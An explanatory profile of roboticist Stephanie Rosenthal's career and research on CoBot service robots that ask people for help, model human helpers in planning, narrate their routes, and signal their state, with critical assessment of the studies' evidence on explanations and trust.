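# Stephanie Rosenthal: Career and Research on Robots That Ask for Help and Explain Themselves

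## Who is Stephanie Rosenthal, and where has the career led?

Stephanie Rosenthal is a computer scientist who studies how robots and people interact, particularly how robots can ask for help and explain what they have done. Most of Rosenthal's publicly documented career was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Rosenthal earned a doctorate, worked as a researcher and later taught.

Rosenthal's field is human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots communicate, work together and judge each other's behaviour. It draws on psychology as well as engineering, because a robot in an office depends on what the people around it understand and will tolerate. Much of Rosenthal's research used CoBot, a family of wheeled service robots that Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon built to do errands and escort visitors. *Verbalization* (2016), by Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso,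 describes the group's robot taking visitors to meetings and carrying objects to offices in three buildings connected by bridges. The robot's map covered all the floors and labelled offices, kitchens, elevators and printers, so a single trip could begin on the third floor of the Gates building and end on the seventh. But CoBot had no arms, so it could not press elevator buttons and could carry a package only if somebody loaded it. The group therefore used symbiotic autonomy, a design in which a robot does tasks for people and asks them for help with what it cannot do itself. With this design, the CoBots drove themselves more than 1,000 km through university buildings.

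### Two robot projects before the doctorate

The earliest publication in *Stephanie Rosenthal*, her entry in the online computer science bibliography dblp, is *GRACE and GEORGE*, a 2003 paper with twenty-two authors, headed by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Reid Simmons. GRACE and GEORGE were robots that competed in a challenge at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Robots in the challenge had to attend the conference more or less as a person would, by finding the registration desk, signing in, getting to the right room and giving a talk.

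The second paper, *Designing robots for long-term social interaction*, followed in 2005, again with Simmons. It was about Valerie, a robot receptionist with an invented personality that gave directions at the entrance of a Carnegie Mellon building. The challenge was to keep people coming back to talk after the novelty wore off, which involved understanding people at least as much as machines. Simmons was interested in both. Carnegie Mellon University's *Reid Simmons* lists human-robot social interaction among the research areas, alongside multi-robot coordination, planning and the formal verification of autonomous systems.

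Rosenthal's contribution to either project is unknown. Rosenthal is listed fifteenth of twenty-two authors on the first paper and sixth of eleven on the second, where the names after the first are in nearly alphabetical order, so the position means little. It is also not certain that Rosenthal was an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon at the time. The dates fit, since the doctorate came nine years after the first paper. But the GRACE and GEORGE team included people from several universities and laboratories, so being on its author list does not show that someone was in Pittsburgh, and dblp lists titles and co-authors without affiliations. The subject of Rosenthal's first degree and the university that awarded it remain unconfirmed.

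### The doctorate, 2012

The bibliography lists no papers by Rosenthal from 2006 to 2008 and three from 2009, all written with Veloso and Anind Dey. Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Stephanie Rosenthal*, an entry in a database of thesis advisers, lists both as supervisors of Rosenthal's 2012 PhD at Carnegie Mellon.

The year and the advisers are therefore reasonably well supported, but the title is less certain. The Mathematics Genealogy Project gives it as *Human Modeling and Interaction for Effective Task Autonomy*, but the finished thesis may instead be titled *Human-Centered Planning for Effective Task Autonomy*. The project accepts additions and corrections from its readers, so its wording is weaker evidence than a title page. It also files the thesis under the subject heading of computer science, which does not establish whether the degree came from the Computer Science Department or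 the Robotics Institute, a separate part of the same school. The other members of the thesis committee are unconfirmed.

Rosenthal's two advisers worked in different areas. Veloso had been on the Carnegie Mellon faculty since the 1990s and worked on planning, learning and teams of robots. Veloso's teams won RoboCup, the international robot soccer championship, several times. Dey worked on context-aware systems, which are programs that adapt to their user's situation, and on how such programs can explain themselves to users. Of the seventeen Rosenthal papers that dblp lists for 2009 to 2012, Rosenthal is first author of sixteen. Veloso is a coauthor of fourteen and Dey of nine, including eight they share.

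Judging by their titles, the papers Rosenthal wrote with Veloso but not Dey tend to be about robots and planning. One models people as providers of observations in a POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when the true state of the world is uncertain). The one paper with Dey but not Veloso is about getting people to label sensor data accurately. With both advisers, Rosenthal wrote about how a robot's questions affect the accuracy of people's answers, how to find out whether anyone in an office is free to help, and when a mobile phone should interrupt its owner.

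The phone belongs in that list because, like the robot, it needs something from a busy person, and interrupting people disrupts what they are doing. Only a few papers from these years are about something else, such as Rosenthal's 2010 study, with Shaun Kane, Jacob Wobbrock and Daniel Avrahami, of small projectors that add guides to on-screen instructions.

CoBot was a group effort. Joydeep Biswas co-wrote a 2010 paper with Rosenthal and Veloso on a personal robot that works in symbiosis with people, and he and Brian Coltin helped write the 2012 and 2015 overview papers on the CoBots. Rosenthal's work on asking for help was one component of a system that also had to navigate and schedule its errands.

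### Microsoft Research and the Software Engineering Institute

In 2013 Rosenthal published two papers with Eric Horvitz and Dan Bohus of Microsoft Research. Ece Kamar, also of Microsoft Research, joined them on the longer one, *Look versus Leap*. It is about the value of information when evidence is high-dimensional and arrives as a stream.

The value of information is a standard quantity in decision theory, and it answers a practical question: should a system act now, or wait and learn more? Write U for the utility of an outcome, a for an action, e for the evidence that might arrive next and C for the cost of the delay. Then the net value of waiting is

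V = E_e[ max_a E(U | a, e) ] − max_a E(U | a) − C

The first term is the expected value of waiting and then picking the best action based on what the system has seen. The second is the expected value of the best action available now. If V is above zero, the system should wait.

Suppose a robot in a lobby sees someone walking towards it and estimates a 60% chance that the person wants help. Offering help gains 10 points if the person wants it and loses 10 if they don't, while staying silent scores 0. Speaking at once has an expected value of 2 points. If one more second of watching would settle the matter, the robot could speak only if the person wants help, which raises the expected value to 6. The robot should therefore wait unless the delay itself loses more than 4 points.

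The sum is easy to compute when e is a single yes-or-no observation. It becomes hard when e is the next stretch of video and sound, because the first term averages over everything the sensors might pick up, and there are far too many possibilities to list. The title of *Look versus Leap* refers to this harder case. The problem is also similar to the one in the doctoral work, where a robot had to weigh what it might learn from a person against the bother of asking.

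The other 2013 paper, *Execution memory for grounding and coordination*, is two pages long, and Rosenthal's co-authors include Veloso and Sarjoun Skaff. In the study of dialogue, grounding is the process by which speakers make sure they have understood each other. Judging by its title, the paper connected a robot's memory of its past actions to its conversations, three years before Rosenthal and Veloso published on robots that narrate their own routes.

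No public source confirms that Rosenthal had a job or an internship at Microsoft Research. These two papers don't establish either, because researchers often co-author across institutions. Veloso co-authored the shorter paper, which shows that Rosenthal still had a tie to Carnegie Mellon.

The evidence for the next post is firmer. Rosenthal's 2016 paper with Sai Selvaraj and Veloso gives Rosenthal's affiliation as the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon that works largely for the US government on software and security. It lists Selvaraj in the university's Robotics Institute and Veloso in its Computer Science Department. So by then Rosenthal was outside Veloso's department but still working with its robot. Rosenthal's job title and the dates of the post are unconfirmed. A 2015 paper with Scott McMillan and Matthew Gaston, on software tools for large-scale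 data analysis, may belong to the same post, since it is the sort of work one would expect from such an institute.

For 2016 to 2018, dblp lists eighteen items for Rosenthal, counting preprints and an edited workshop volume, compared with seventeen for the four years that ended with the doctorate. Ten of the eighteen are with Veloso, including the first work on verbalization (converting a robot's recorded experience, such as a route it travelled, into natural language), a study of lights that signal what a mobile robot is doing, and several papers on explaining the output of neural networks. Four others are with the roboticist Siddhartha Srinivasa, mostly on the language people use to instruct a robot that handles objects alongside them.

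Veloso is by far Rosenthal's most frequent co-author, appearing on 26 of the 55 items listed. Their last joint item dates from 2018. Veloso went on to head AI research at the bank J.P. Morgan, and Rosenthal's later papers have other co-authors.

### Back to Carnegie Mellon, and the present role

Rosenthal's move from the Software Engineering Institute to a teaching post is the least documented part of the career. Rosenthal may have held a post at Chatham University, also in Pittsburgh, but this is unconfirmed. A 2020 paper with Tingting (Rachel) Chung about a data science major suggests that Rosenthal was involved in an undergraduate programme, but the bibliography does not show which university offered it.

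By 2019 Rosenthal was working with Simmons again. In *Autonomous Agents*, Rosenthal and Simmons (2023) report that they planned a joint undergraduate course at Carnegie Mellon in early 2019 and hired three undergraduates that summer to build equipment for it. Rosenthal had probably joined the faculty by then, since people rarely hire students for a university that does not employ them, but no source gives a starting date.

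The first firm job title for Rosenthal comes from *The Salad Days of AI* (Spice, 2020), a Carnegie Mellon news article dated 17 December 2020. It describes Rosenthal as an assistant teaching professor in the Computer Science Department, and Simmons as a research professor there and in the Robotics Institute. Their 2023 paper lists both under the School of Computer Science, without ranks. Besides their classroom work, the two published with Moshe Mash in 2021 and 2022 on how data scientists work and on predicting when they get stuck. Simmons, the first author of Rosenthal's first paper, was again a close colleague some twenty years later.

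Rosenthal continued to research robots while teaching, but the work involved less engineering and more psychology. Elizabeth J. Carter co-wrote five items with Rosenthal between 2020 and 2024, including a study of what people wrote on social media when a robot stopped operating and another of how people judge a robot that puts somebody else's task before theirs. Based on her name and subject, Carter is very probably the Liz Carter listed on TBD Lab's *People* page as a project scientist at the Robotics Institute who has a doctorate in psychology from Carnegie Mellon and studies how people interact with social robots. Laura Hiatt, the other regular collaborator of this period, co-wrote three papers with Rosenthal, two of them also with Carter.

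Rosenthal's most recent dated affiliation is "Microsoft Corporation and Carnegie Mellon University", as listed by the Symposium on Educational Advances in Artificial Intelligence (EAAI, 2024), which meets each year alongside the AAAI conference. The symposium named Rosenthal and Narges Norouzi of the University of California, Berkeley, as co-chairs of its March 2025 meeting. The latest notice on its website is from June 2024, so the affiliation probably dates from the middle of that year.

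The EAAI listing gives no job title for either institution, so Rosenthal may have moved to Microsoft and kept a connection with the university, or may have held two part-time posts. The listing names the corporation rather than Microsoft Research, where Horvitz, Bohus and Kamar worked, so it is no evidence of a return to the group behind the 2013 papers. It is unconfirmed whether Rosenthal still has both affiliations, and the publication record does not settle the question because the newest items in the dblp entry, last updated on 26 February 2026, are from 2024.

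## How did the doctoral research get robots to ask people for help?

Rosenthal's doctoral research started from the premise that robots will always have limits, and that the people around them can often make up for those limits with little effort. CoBot could plan a good route through a building, but it had no arms and sometimes lost track of where it was. A visitor doesn't know the way but can easily open a door or read the number on it. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes a task that combined these abilities, in which CoBot escorted a visitor through a day of meetings.

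In *Planning for Symbiotic Robot Autonomy*, Veloso (2013) later sorted the limits that lead a robot to ask for help into things it cannot do, does not know or cannot find. On the visitor task, CoBot could not pour coffee and did not always know its location, so it asked the visitor or someone else nearby for help. In return, CoBot guided the visitor, got them drinks, told them about the people and laboratories on the route, and emailed the next host if a meeting overran.

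This exchange separates symbiotic autonomy from earlier systems in which a person supervised the robot and could take over. CoBot's helpers answered a question or did one small job, and the robot went on making its own decisions. This also made the robot cheaper to run, because nobody had to watch it all day.

### When to ask

CoBot estimated the probability that it could complete an action by itself and asked for help if that probability fell below a threshold. For opening a door the probability was zero, so it always asked. Navigation was harder to judge. CoBot tracked its position with a particle filter, which keeps many weighted guesses about where the robot is and updates them as readings arrive, in this case from WiFi signals. CoBot could tell that it might be lost if the guesses were spread over more than two metres, or if some implied that it should turn and others that it should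 carry on.

Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso sent CoBot along an 818-metre route on one floor for a schedule of twelve meetings, and varied which warning signs would make it ask for help.

| When CoBot asked | Questions | Seconds waiting for help | Seconds driving | Replanning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1,666 | 3,349 |
| Guesses too spread out | 25 | 200 | 1,523 | 64 |
| Guesses disagreed on the next move | 38 | 304 | 1,495 | 38 |
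| Either sign | 62 | 496 | 1,511 | 61 |
| Both signs together | 8 | 64 | 1,547 | 1,601 |

Help always shortened the driving, because CoBot overshot fewer rooms and junctions. But asking also takes time, and CoBot finished the schedule sooner with help than without it only under the strictest rule, in 1,653 seconds compared with 1,692. Under that rule, it never asked in a corridor, where every guess implied the same move.

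The saving depends on quick answers, though. The waiting times come to exactly eight seconds per question under every rule. The strictest rule saved 39 seconds with eight questions, so asking would have saved no time if each answer had taken five seconds longer.

The team then invited five people who had never been in the building to follow CoBot to four meetings. All five reached their meetings and answered the robot's questions. Four thought it asked too many, but four said they would use it again, and the other said they would if it asked fewer. The sample was very small, but the visitors disagreed about how many questions were too many. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that the robot should assign each visitor their own weights for the inconvenience of being asked, arriving late or waiting for a drink, and choose actions that keep the total low.

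### How to word the question

A robot can also ask less if the answers it gets are better. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso addressed this problem in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (2009) and again in a 2012 journal article with two experiments. Both experiments used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person controls some or all of what the robot does. In one, people built things out of blocks while a toy robot asked them what shape it was looking at. In the other, a full-sized mobile robot asked people where it was.

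The experiments varied four kinds of information in a robot's question: what was around it, its best guess, how unsure it was, and feedback about the sensors behind the guess. A made-up question with the first three might be: "I can see an elevator on my left. I think this is the seventh floor, but I'm not sure. Where am I?"

The same combination produced the most accurate answers in both experiments, and it did better than the one a group of human-robot interaction experts had predicted would be best. Goodwin (2012) writes in *Ask The Right Question*, a blog summary of the article, that the participants were working against the clock and could ignore the robot. They needed context to answer correctly, and they took more care when the robot expressed uncertainty, although they did not seem to notice that it was uncertain. If that is right, designers can't find good wording just by asking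 people what helped them. The experts' failed prediction suggests that designers can't safely rely on intuition either.

The 2009 study influenced how CoBot asked visitors for its location. The robot showed a map and asked the visitor to click on the robot's exact position, which was the most specific question available. It then spread its guesses about where it was around that point, in case the visitor was slightly off.

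### People as a source of observations

A robot escorting a visitor has someone beside it all day, but a delivery robot has to find its helpers, and some of them will be out or give wrong answers. Rosenthal and Veloso's *Modeling humans as observation providers using POMDPs* (2011) and Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey's *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (2011) include these people in the robot's planning model.

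A POMDP suits the problem because the robot never sees its true state. It holds a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and picks actions that should earn the most reward given that belief. The 2011 model has these parts:

- The states are the places where the robot might be. Each helper belongs to one place, such as an office.
- The actions are the robot's movements, plus the action of asking.
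- The observations are the robot's sensor readings, one possible answer for each place, and a "null" observation for getting no reply.
- The transition function gives the probability that an action takes the robot from one state to another. Asking leaves it where it is.
- The observation function gives the probability of each observation, given the state and the action.
- The rewards include a gain for reaching the goal and a loss, λ, whenever a person answers. λ is the cost of asking, and it can differ from person to person.

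People enter through the observation function. Write α for a person's availability, the probability that they reply at all, and η for their accuracy, the probability that a reply is right. Then

P(right answer) = αη

P(wrong answer) = α(1 − η)

P(no answer) = 1 − α

As a made-up example, suppose someone is available with probability 0.6 and, when available, answers correctly with probability 0.9. The robot gets a right answer 54% of the time, a wrong one 6% of the time and none 40% of the time. The expected penalty for asking is 0.6λ, because the penalty λ applies only when someone replies.

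The robot can also learn from silence in this model. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be outside either of two offices. The occupant of the first replies 60% of the time, and the occupant of the second replies 20% of the time. If the robot asks and hears nothing, it should now assign a two-thirds probability to being outside the second office, because silence is twice as likely there (80% compared with 40%).

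The model treats people differently from sensors because a robot can average out a noisy sensor by reading it repeatedly, but asking the same person again is unlikely to produce a different answer. So if nobody replies, the robot takes its best action other than asking.

Rosenthal and colleagues' weakest assumption is that a person who doesn't reply to the robot's question was not bothered by it. This holds when the office is empty, but not when someone looks up, loses their train of thought and decides to ignore the robot. The assumption also makes the robot more likely to try people who may not be there.

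### Learning who answers and who is right

Nobody knows these probabilities when a robot first arrives in a building. Earlier learning methods relied on a person who was always available and always correct to tell the robot its true state. They also had to solve the planning problem between a thousand and a million times, even for small problems. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey wanted the robot to learn from ordinary people while it worked.

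Their algorithm mixes trips that follow the current best plan with random actions that may turn up something new. After each question it adjusts its estimate of availability. If b is the robot's belief that it is at a given place and t is the number of runs so far, then the new estimate there is

α_new = (1 − b/t) α_old + b/t if someone replied

α_new = (1 − b/t) α_old if nobody did

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on the tenth run the old estimate is 0.5 and the belief is 0.8. A reply raises the estimate to 0.54, and silence lowers it to 0.46. The algorithm updates accuracy in a similar way, by comparing the answer with the places where the robot believes it might be.

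Weighting by belief is necessary because the robot may not know whose door it is at, but it also causes errors. If one person is always in and their neighbour never is, a robot that is unsure of its location will count some of the neighbour's failures to answer against the person who is always in, so the estimates may never settle on the true values.

To save computation, the robot makes a new plan only when a statistical test shows, with 95% confidence, that its estimates differ from those used to make the current plan.

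The test was a simulation with five states and two helpers, who were available 70% and 40% of the time. The algorithm estimated these rates at 67% and 41%, and its estimates usually settled within 1,000 to 2,000 runs. It had to replan only 20 to 30 times to learn availability, and about ten more times to learn accuracy as well.

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey write that their algorithm earned more reward than one that only explored and one that only followed its current best plan, but the averages they report support only the first comparison. Their algorithm averaged 3.0, compared with −0.2 for pure exploration and 4.7 for always following the plan, with 5.6 the best possible. They argue that the plan-following version was erratic and earned very little when it started on the path with the less available helper. This is a reasonable argument that their algorithm was more consistent, but it does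 not show a higher average. A thousand runs would also mean many visits to the same few offices, and the simulation did not account for helpers getting tired of being asked.

### Were people willing to help?

The approach depends on people wanting to help. In the 2015 overview of the CoBots, which accompanies Veloso (2017), in *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*, the group says it assumes requests are simple for people, such as pressing an elevator button. Under the 2010 definition, the robot also does things for people in return, which gives them a reason to agree. But the person who helps at the elevator may not be the one who benefits from the delivery.

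Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey tested the idea by studying 78 offices in their building. Several occupants were willing to help, and some would leave their offices to move chairs out of the robot's way. But their work schedules limited when they could help, and an available person was not always near the robot.

The three then used the availability data to plan a trip to a laboratory, on a map of part of the building that included 37 offices. Their planner chose a longer route over the shortest one because it passed more people who were likely to be in. They concluded that this would lead to more successful trips. That is plausible, but their evidence was a planned route, not a count of completed trips.

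Rosenthal and Veloso later studied requests for bigger favours in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (2012). Some help is possible only in one place, such as at the elevator or the coffee machine, and the robot may need to bring someone there. The researchers gave a 100-question survey to fifty people recruited through a university website for research volunteers.

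Most people were willing to walk up to 15 metres, and 17% said they would come from anywhere in the building. When somebody might already be at the elevator, 60% thought the robot should look there before trying an office. For coffee, 80% thought so. People's willingness also depended on whether they were in a meeting and on how often and how recently the robot had asked them.

People also disliked making an unnecessary trip. If they had walked to the elevator and found nobody else there, 69% said they would help again within eight hours. That fell to 47% if somebody else had turned up who could have pressed the button. Even then, 83% said they would help again at some point. These answers were about an imagined robot, and it is easier to agree to help in a survey than to interrupt real work.

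### Waiting at the elevator or fetching someone

The survey shaped an algorithm for deciding whether the robot should go looking for help, and where. The robot always goes to the elevator first, because someone about to use it can help with almost no extra effort, but it is difficult to decide how long the robot should wait there.

Rosenthal and Veloso used the ski-rental problem to decide how long CoBot should wait for help. A skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski can rent until the fees equal the price of skis, and then buy. They will never pay more than twice what they would have paid if they had known the number of days in advance. Similarly, CoBot waits for a limited time and then goes to fetch someone, which keeps the total time within twice the expected time of going straight to an office.

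To choose the office, the robot compares expected costs. Leaving out the terms for wasted trips and for helpers who don't know what to do, the cost of trying an office is

cost = travel + α(asking + w × walk back) + (1 − αw) × failure

α is again the chance that the person is in, and w is the chance that they agree to help. Failure is a fixed penalty for not finding a helper. Because the penalty is large, the robot can do better by passing a nearby office whose occupant usually refuses and going to a more distant one where someone will probably agree. The full version would also work out what to do after every possible refusal, but that takes too long to compute in a building with many offices.

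In simulation, a robot that only waited at the elevator took an average of 5 minutes to find help on one floor and 10 on another. A robot that went straight to the offices almost always found help in under 3 minutes but interrupted someone every time. A method that combined the two fell between them in speed. It halved office visits on the busier floor and cut them by 20% on the other.

The real robot's results were harder to interpret. CoBot first completed 66 trips between floors by only waiting at the elevator for help, which came after an average of one minute. That was much faster than the simulation had predicted, because people were curious and often followed the robot. By the time Rosenthal and Veloso tried the full algorithm, the novelty had worn off, and CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds before leaving to find someone. They compare this favourably with the 5 to 10 minutes expected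 from waiting alone, but the 190 seconds leave out the time spent finding a person and bringing them back. The novelty effect is probably the more useful result, since it means that a short trial can overestimate how helpful people will be later.

### The CoBots in everyday use

Carnegie Mellon University says a CoBot was first released to everyone in the Gates Hillman Center on 23 September 2011. By then, the robots' plans included asking for help, such as asking someone to press the elevator buttons on a trip between floors. Veloso also says that if no help came and a robot stopped making progress, it sent an email.

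Four CoBots covered the 1,000 km over three years, according to *CoBots*, a 2015 overview by Veloso, Biswas and colleagues. By January 2017 Veloso put the total at over 1,200 km. The 2015 paper also reports that the robots travelled an average of 8.1 km before an operator had to step in when they used a new method, developed by Biswas, of working out their location, compared with 4.8 km with the method it replaced. The distance increased by the most kilometres on the ninth floor of the Gates building, from 5.3 km to 20 km, and by the largest proportion on a floor with a big open atrium and movable furniture, where it rose about sevenfold, from 0.6 km to 4.4 km.

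Those figures are mainly evidence of how well the navigation system worked. They count interventions by operators, so a trip on which a passer-by pressed the elevator buttons presumably still counted as autonomous.

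## How can a robot explain what it did, and do explanations help people?

The CoBots did most of their work out of their developers' sight. When one arrived at an office, people couldn't tell by looking at it what route it had taken or what had happened on the way. The logs recorded this, but even the people who had built the robot took a long time to read them. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso proposed verbalization in 2016 to address this problem.

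Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no other robot that narrated its plans and experience in plain English. They argued that one standard account would not suit everyone. A researcher looking for a fault wants to know every step, an office worker may only want to know why a delivery was late, and a visitor walking beside the robot might ask how far they have come.

### One route, many descriptions

The verbalization space is the set of ways to tell one experience. It has three dimensions, and a user can set each one separately.

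| Dimension | What it changes | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | 1: map coordinates. 2: angles, distances and times. 3: left turns, right turns and straight stretches. 4: rooms, corridors and other landmarks |
| Locality | The part of the route | The whole route, one region (a building or a floor), or the area around one landmark |
| Specificity | The amount of detail | General Picture: start, finish, and total distance or time. Summary: the same for each floor. Detailed Narrative: every stretch of the route |

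Four levels of abstraction, three of locality and three of specificity give 36 possible versions of any route.

The algorithm takes the route, a map and the user's three settings. The map consists of points, each with its coordinates, building and floor, and of straight edges that record the distance and travel time between two points. Besides its labels for offices and other landmarks, the map has lists of the points that make up each corridor and bridge. The algorithm then has six steps:

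1. Choose the vocabulary that fits the abstraction level.
2. Label the points on the route with the landmarks, corridors and bridges from the map.
3. Cut the route down to the part the user wants to hear about.
4. Divide that part into segments. A General Picture has one segment, a Summary has one per floor, and a Detailed Narrative covers every edge, merging neighbours that share a label.
5. Fill in a sentence template for each segment. The template for a corridor, for example, needs only the corridor's name, and the program picks the verb at random from a short list to avoid repetition.
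6. Join the sentences with "then".

Rosenthal and colleagues demonstrated this on a trip from office 3201 to office 7416, four floors up. The detailed version described the trip in seven parts, using landmarks. CoBot started from office 3201, went through the 3200 corridor, took the elevator to the seventh floor, crossed a bridge, passed the kitchen, went through the 7400 corridor and reached office 7416. A companion who only wanted to know how far they had gone on the seventh floor would hear one sentence: "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

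To check that the settings worked, the team generated all 36 versions of the narrative for each of 24 routes, 864 narratives in total, and counted the words and numbers in them. Detailed Narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the level of abstraction, compared with 14 to 21 for Summaries and 10 to 18 for General Pictures. Summaries were so short partly because half the routes stayed on one floor, where a Summary and a General Picture are identical. The test confirmed that the algorithm varies its output, but it involved no listeners, so it could not show whether people understood the narratives or found them useful.

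The method also left some of the original questions unanswered. It worked from the route plan and used the same wording for trips CoBot was about to make and trips it had finished. It could use actual travel times, so a delay might show up as a large number of seconds, but its input didn't include the cause. The office worker with the late delivery would learn where the robot had been but not why it was late.

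### Asking for more or less detail

Most people would not know how to ask for "Level 4, Global Environment, Detailed Narrative", so Vittorio Perera, Selvaraj, Rosenthal and Veloso wanted CoBot to infer the settings from an ordinary request and adjust them as the conversation went on (*Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization*, 2016).

The researchers collected 2,400 requests from 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants imagined that CoBot had just arrived at their office, wrote a request for an account of its route, saw an example reply, and then wrote a second request for something different. Each participant did this twelve times. The researchers used the requests to train a program to sort sentences into six categories, one for each end of each dimension. The best version, which used logistic regression, chose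 the right category 73.37% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

The survey may have made the task easier than it would be in real conversation. For instance, the researchers asked participants how they would get the robot to "thoroughly" recount its path, and some participants probably repeated the researchers' words.

In one demonstration, a user asked CoBot exactly how it had arrived, and the robot listed each stretch of its route with the time in seconds. When the user asked about the open area, the robot described only that part. The user then asked it to rephrase this in terms of what it had computed, and it gave the coordinates.

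The system did less well with seven people who tried it on new requests. Each discussed four routes, and the program chose the intended category for 46 of their 84 requests (55%). Perera and colleagues put the overall success rate at 64%, but they counted every correctly categorised request as a success, including eight where the participant said the new description did not match their expectations. Participants said the description matched in 40 cases (48%) and matched or almost matched in 52 (62%). Perera and colleagues reasonably point out that a wrong answer matters less in a dialogue, because the user can ask again.

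The paper acknowledges partial funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, and from US government sources, including the Department of Defense. The first verbalization paper acknowledges only Defense Department funding, through the department's contract for the Software Engineering Institute. Veloso presented the work at a workshop on beneficial AI on 5 January 2017, and the Future of Life Institute hosts the slides. The grant and the talk both concerned robots that people can understand, and neither is evidence of Rosenthal's views on the wider risks of AI.

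### Lights for people at a distance

Speech and on-screen text don't help someone at the other end of a corridor, who can't tell whether a stationary CoBot has finished a job, is stuck behind something or needs help with the elevator. Kim Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso studied whether a strip of coloured lights could make this clear. A green bar grew as the robot progressed through a task, a fast red flash meant something was blocking its path, and a slow blue pulse meant it was waiting for a person.

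The team showed 42 people nine short videos of CoBot, with the robot's lights on for half the participants and off for the other half. After each video, participants chose one of four explanations for what the robot was doing. Those who saw the lights were right 76% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. The team had designed each light animation for one scenario and also used it in two others, but the benefit did not differ significantly between scenarios.

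The results on trust were weaker. Baraka and colleagues report that trust in robots rose more among people who saw the lights, but they measured this by asking whether participants agreed that they now trusted robots less. People who saw the lights disagreed more strongly, averaging 4.29 on a five-point scale compared with 3.52. Someone whose trust had not changed could also disagree, so the answers don't clearly show an increase. When the researchers asked directly how much participants trusted CoBot, or robots in general, the two groups did not differ significantly.

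### From describing to explaining

In a 2017 master's thesis supervised by Rosenthal and Veloso, *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, Selvaraj distinguishes descriptions from explanations. "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, but it becomes an explanation if the robot adds that this was the shortest path. By that definition, the 2016 algorithm produced descriptions.

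Selvaraj also wanted to reduce the manual work of annotating maps, which somebody had to do for each new building before CoBot could mention a place such as a kitchen. As a first step, he trained a neural network to recognise from a camera image which floor the robot had reached when it left the elevator. The network made no mistakes on a new set of test images the robot had collected on trips between floors.

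The network's answers also needed explaining, because a neural network does not output reasons for them. Selvaraj found the parts of the image that most influenced the network's decision and used a second network to name the objects there. The robot could then cite those objects as its reason for deciding it was on a particular floor.

The explanation can't be better than the method used to find the influential parts of the image, and researchers had mostly compared such methods by eye or by asking people. Selvaraj developed a numerical test that combined the pixels a method ranked highest (the top 5% or 25%) with a blurred or blank version of the image, then scored the method using the network's response. This tests whether the pixels matter to the network, but not whether the explanation makes sense to a person.

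Rosenthal and Veloso worked on the same problem with other students. dblp lists two preprints on explaining convolutional neural networks, which are commonly used for images. The first, from 2017 with Benjamin Lengerich, Sandeep Konam and Eric Xing, is on visual explanations. The second, from 2018 with Konam and Ian Quah, is on automatically labelling patterns in patches.

### Language models as narrators

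Large language models have since made it possible to narrate a robot's experience without writing a template for each kind of event. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) presents one such system, RONAR, which summarizes what a robot has experienced and also narrates while the robot works. Operators can follow the narration live and step in, or review recorded data later.

RONAR also has a more specific purpose than the 2016 system. Its designers wanted to help the robot analyse its own failures and help people identify failures more quickly, and they planned experiments on both. Those experiments are a more demanding test than counting words, and they are closer to the needs of the user Rosenthal and colleagues had in mind, a researcher searching through logs.

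Templates still have the advantage of limiting errors. CoBot could fill its sentences only with entries from its route and map, so its narratives could be wrong only if the route or map was wrong. A language model can describe events that no programmer anticipated, but it can also invent plausible details. An operator who relies on the narration to diagnose a fault would need a way to check it against the log.

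### Does an explanation make people trust a robot?

The 2016 verbalization paper cited earlier findings that explanations increase people's trust in machine-learning applications. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2021) wrote that researchers had done little to study whether explanations do the same for a robot moving around a room, and ran an experiment with sixty people.

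They measured trust with questionnaires and through neglect tolerance, which is a person's willingness to get on with their own task while a robot works. Each participant played Snake, a computer game in which the player steers a growing line around the screen without hitting anything, and could not pause it. Meanwhile, a small robot called Cozmo drove across a map about a metre wide, and the participant had to press a button if it entered a certain kind of square, such as one with a comet. People who trusted the robot should look up less often and play better.

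All participants were told which squares to watch for. Half were also told that the robot was "programmed to avoid" those squares, and this was the whole explanation. Each person watched three runs of about a minute each, all on different maps. The robot made no error in one run, one error early in another, and one error near the end of the third. The order of these conditions varied, and participants believed they were seeing three different robots.

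Contrary to Rosenthal and Carter's expectations, the explanation did not improve play or raise trust ratings overall. On the first two maps, people who had received the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games, but the difference had disappeared by the third. This interaction between explanation and map was statistically significant for both key presses (p = 0.045) and losses (p = 0.014), although the comparisons between individual groups were not. Rosenthal and Carter concluded that an explanation can help counteract a robot's novelty, but that by the third run everyone understood how the robot behaved and the explanation no longer mattered.

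That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The maps always came in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of the third map itself. Rosenthal and Carter acknowledge that the order may have affected the results. They also tested several measures of play and sixteen questionnaire items, and with that many tests, one or two results near p = 0.05 could easily occur by chance.

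Rosenthal and Carter also argue that questionnaires are not sensitive enough to catch subtle changes in trust. Their results for explanations fit this claim, since explanations changed how people played but not how much they said they trusted the robot. For errors, however, the questionnaires were the more sensitive measure. Ratings of trust, reliability and dependability all fell after an error (p < 0.0001 for each), while the clearest overall effect on play was a slower rate of key presses (p = 0.029). Rosenthal and Carter nevertheless write in their introduction that the surveys showed no difference in trust when the robot made errors.

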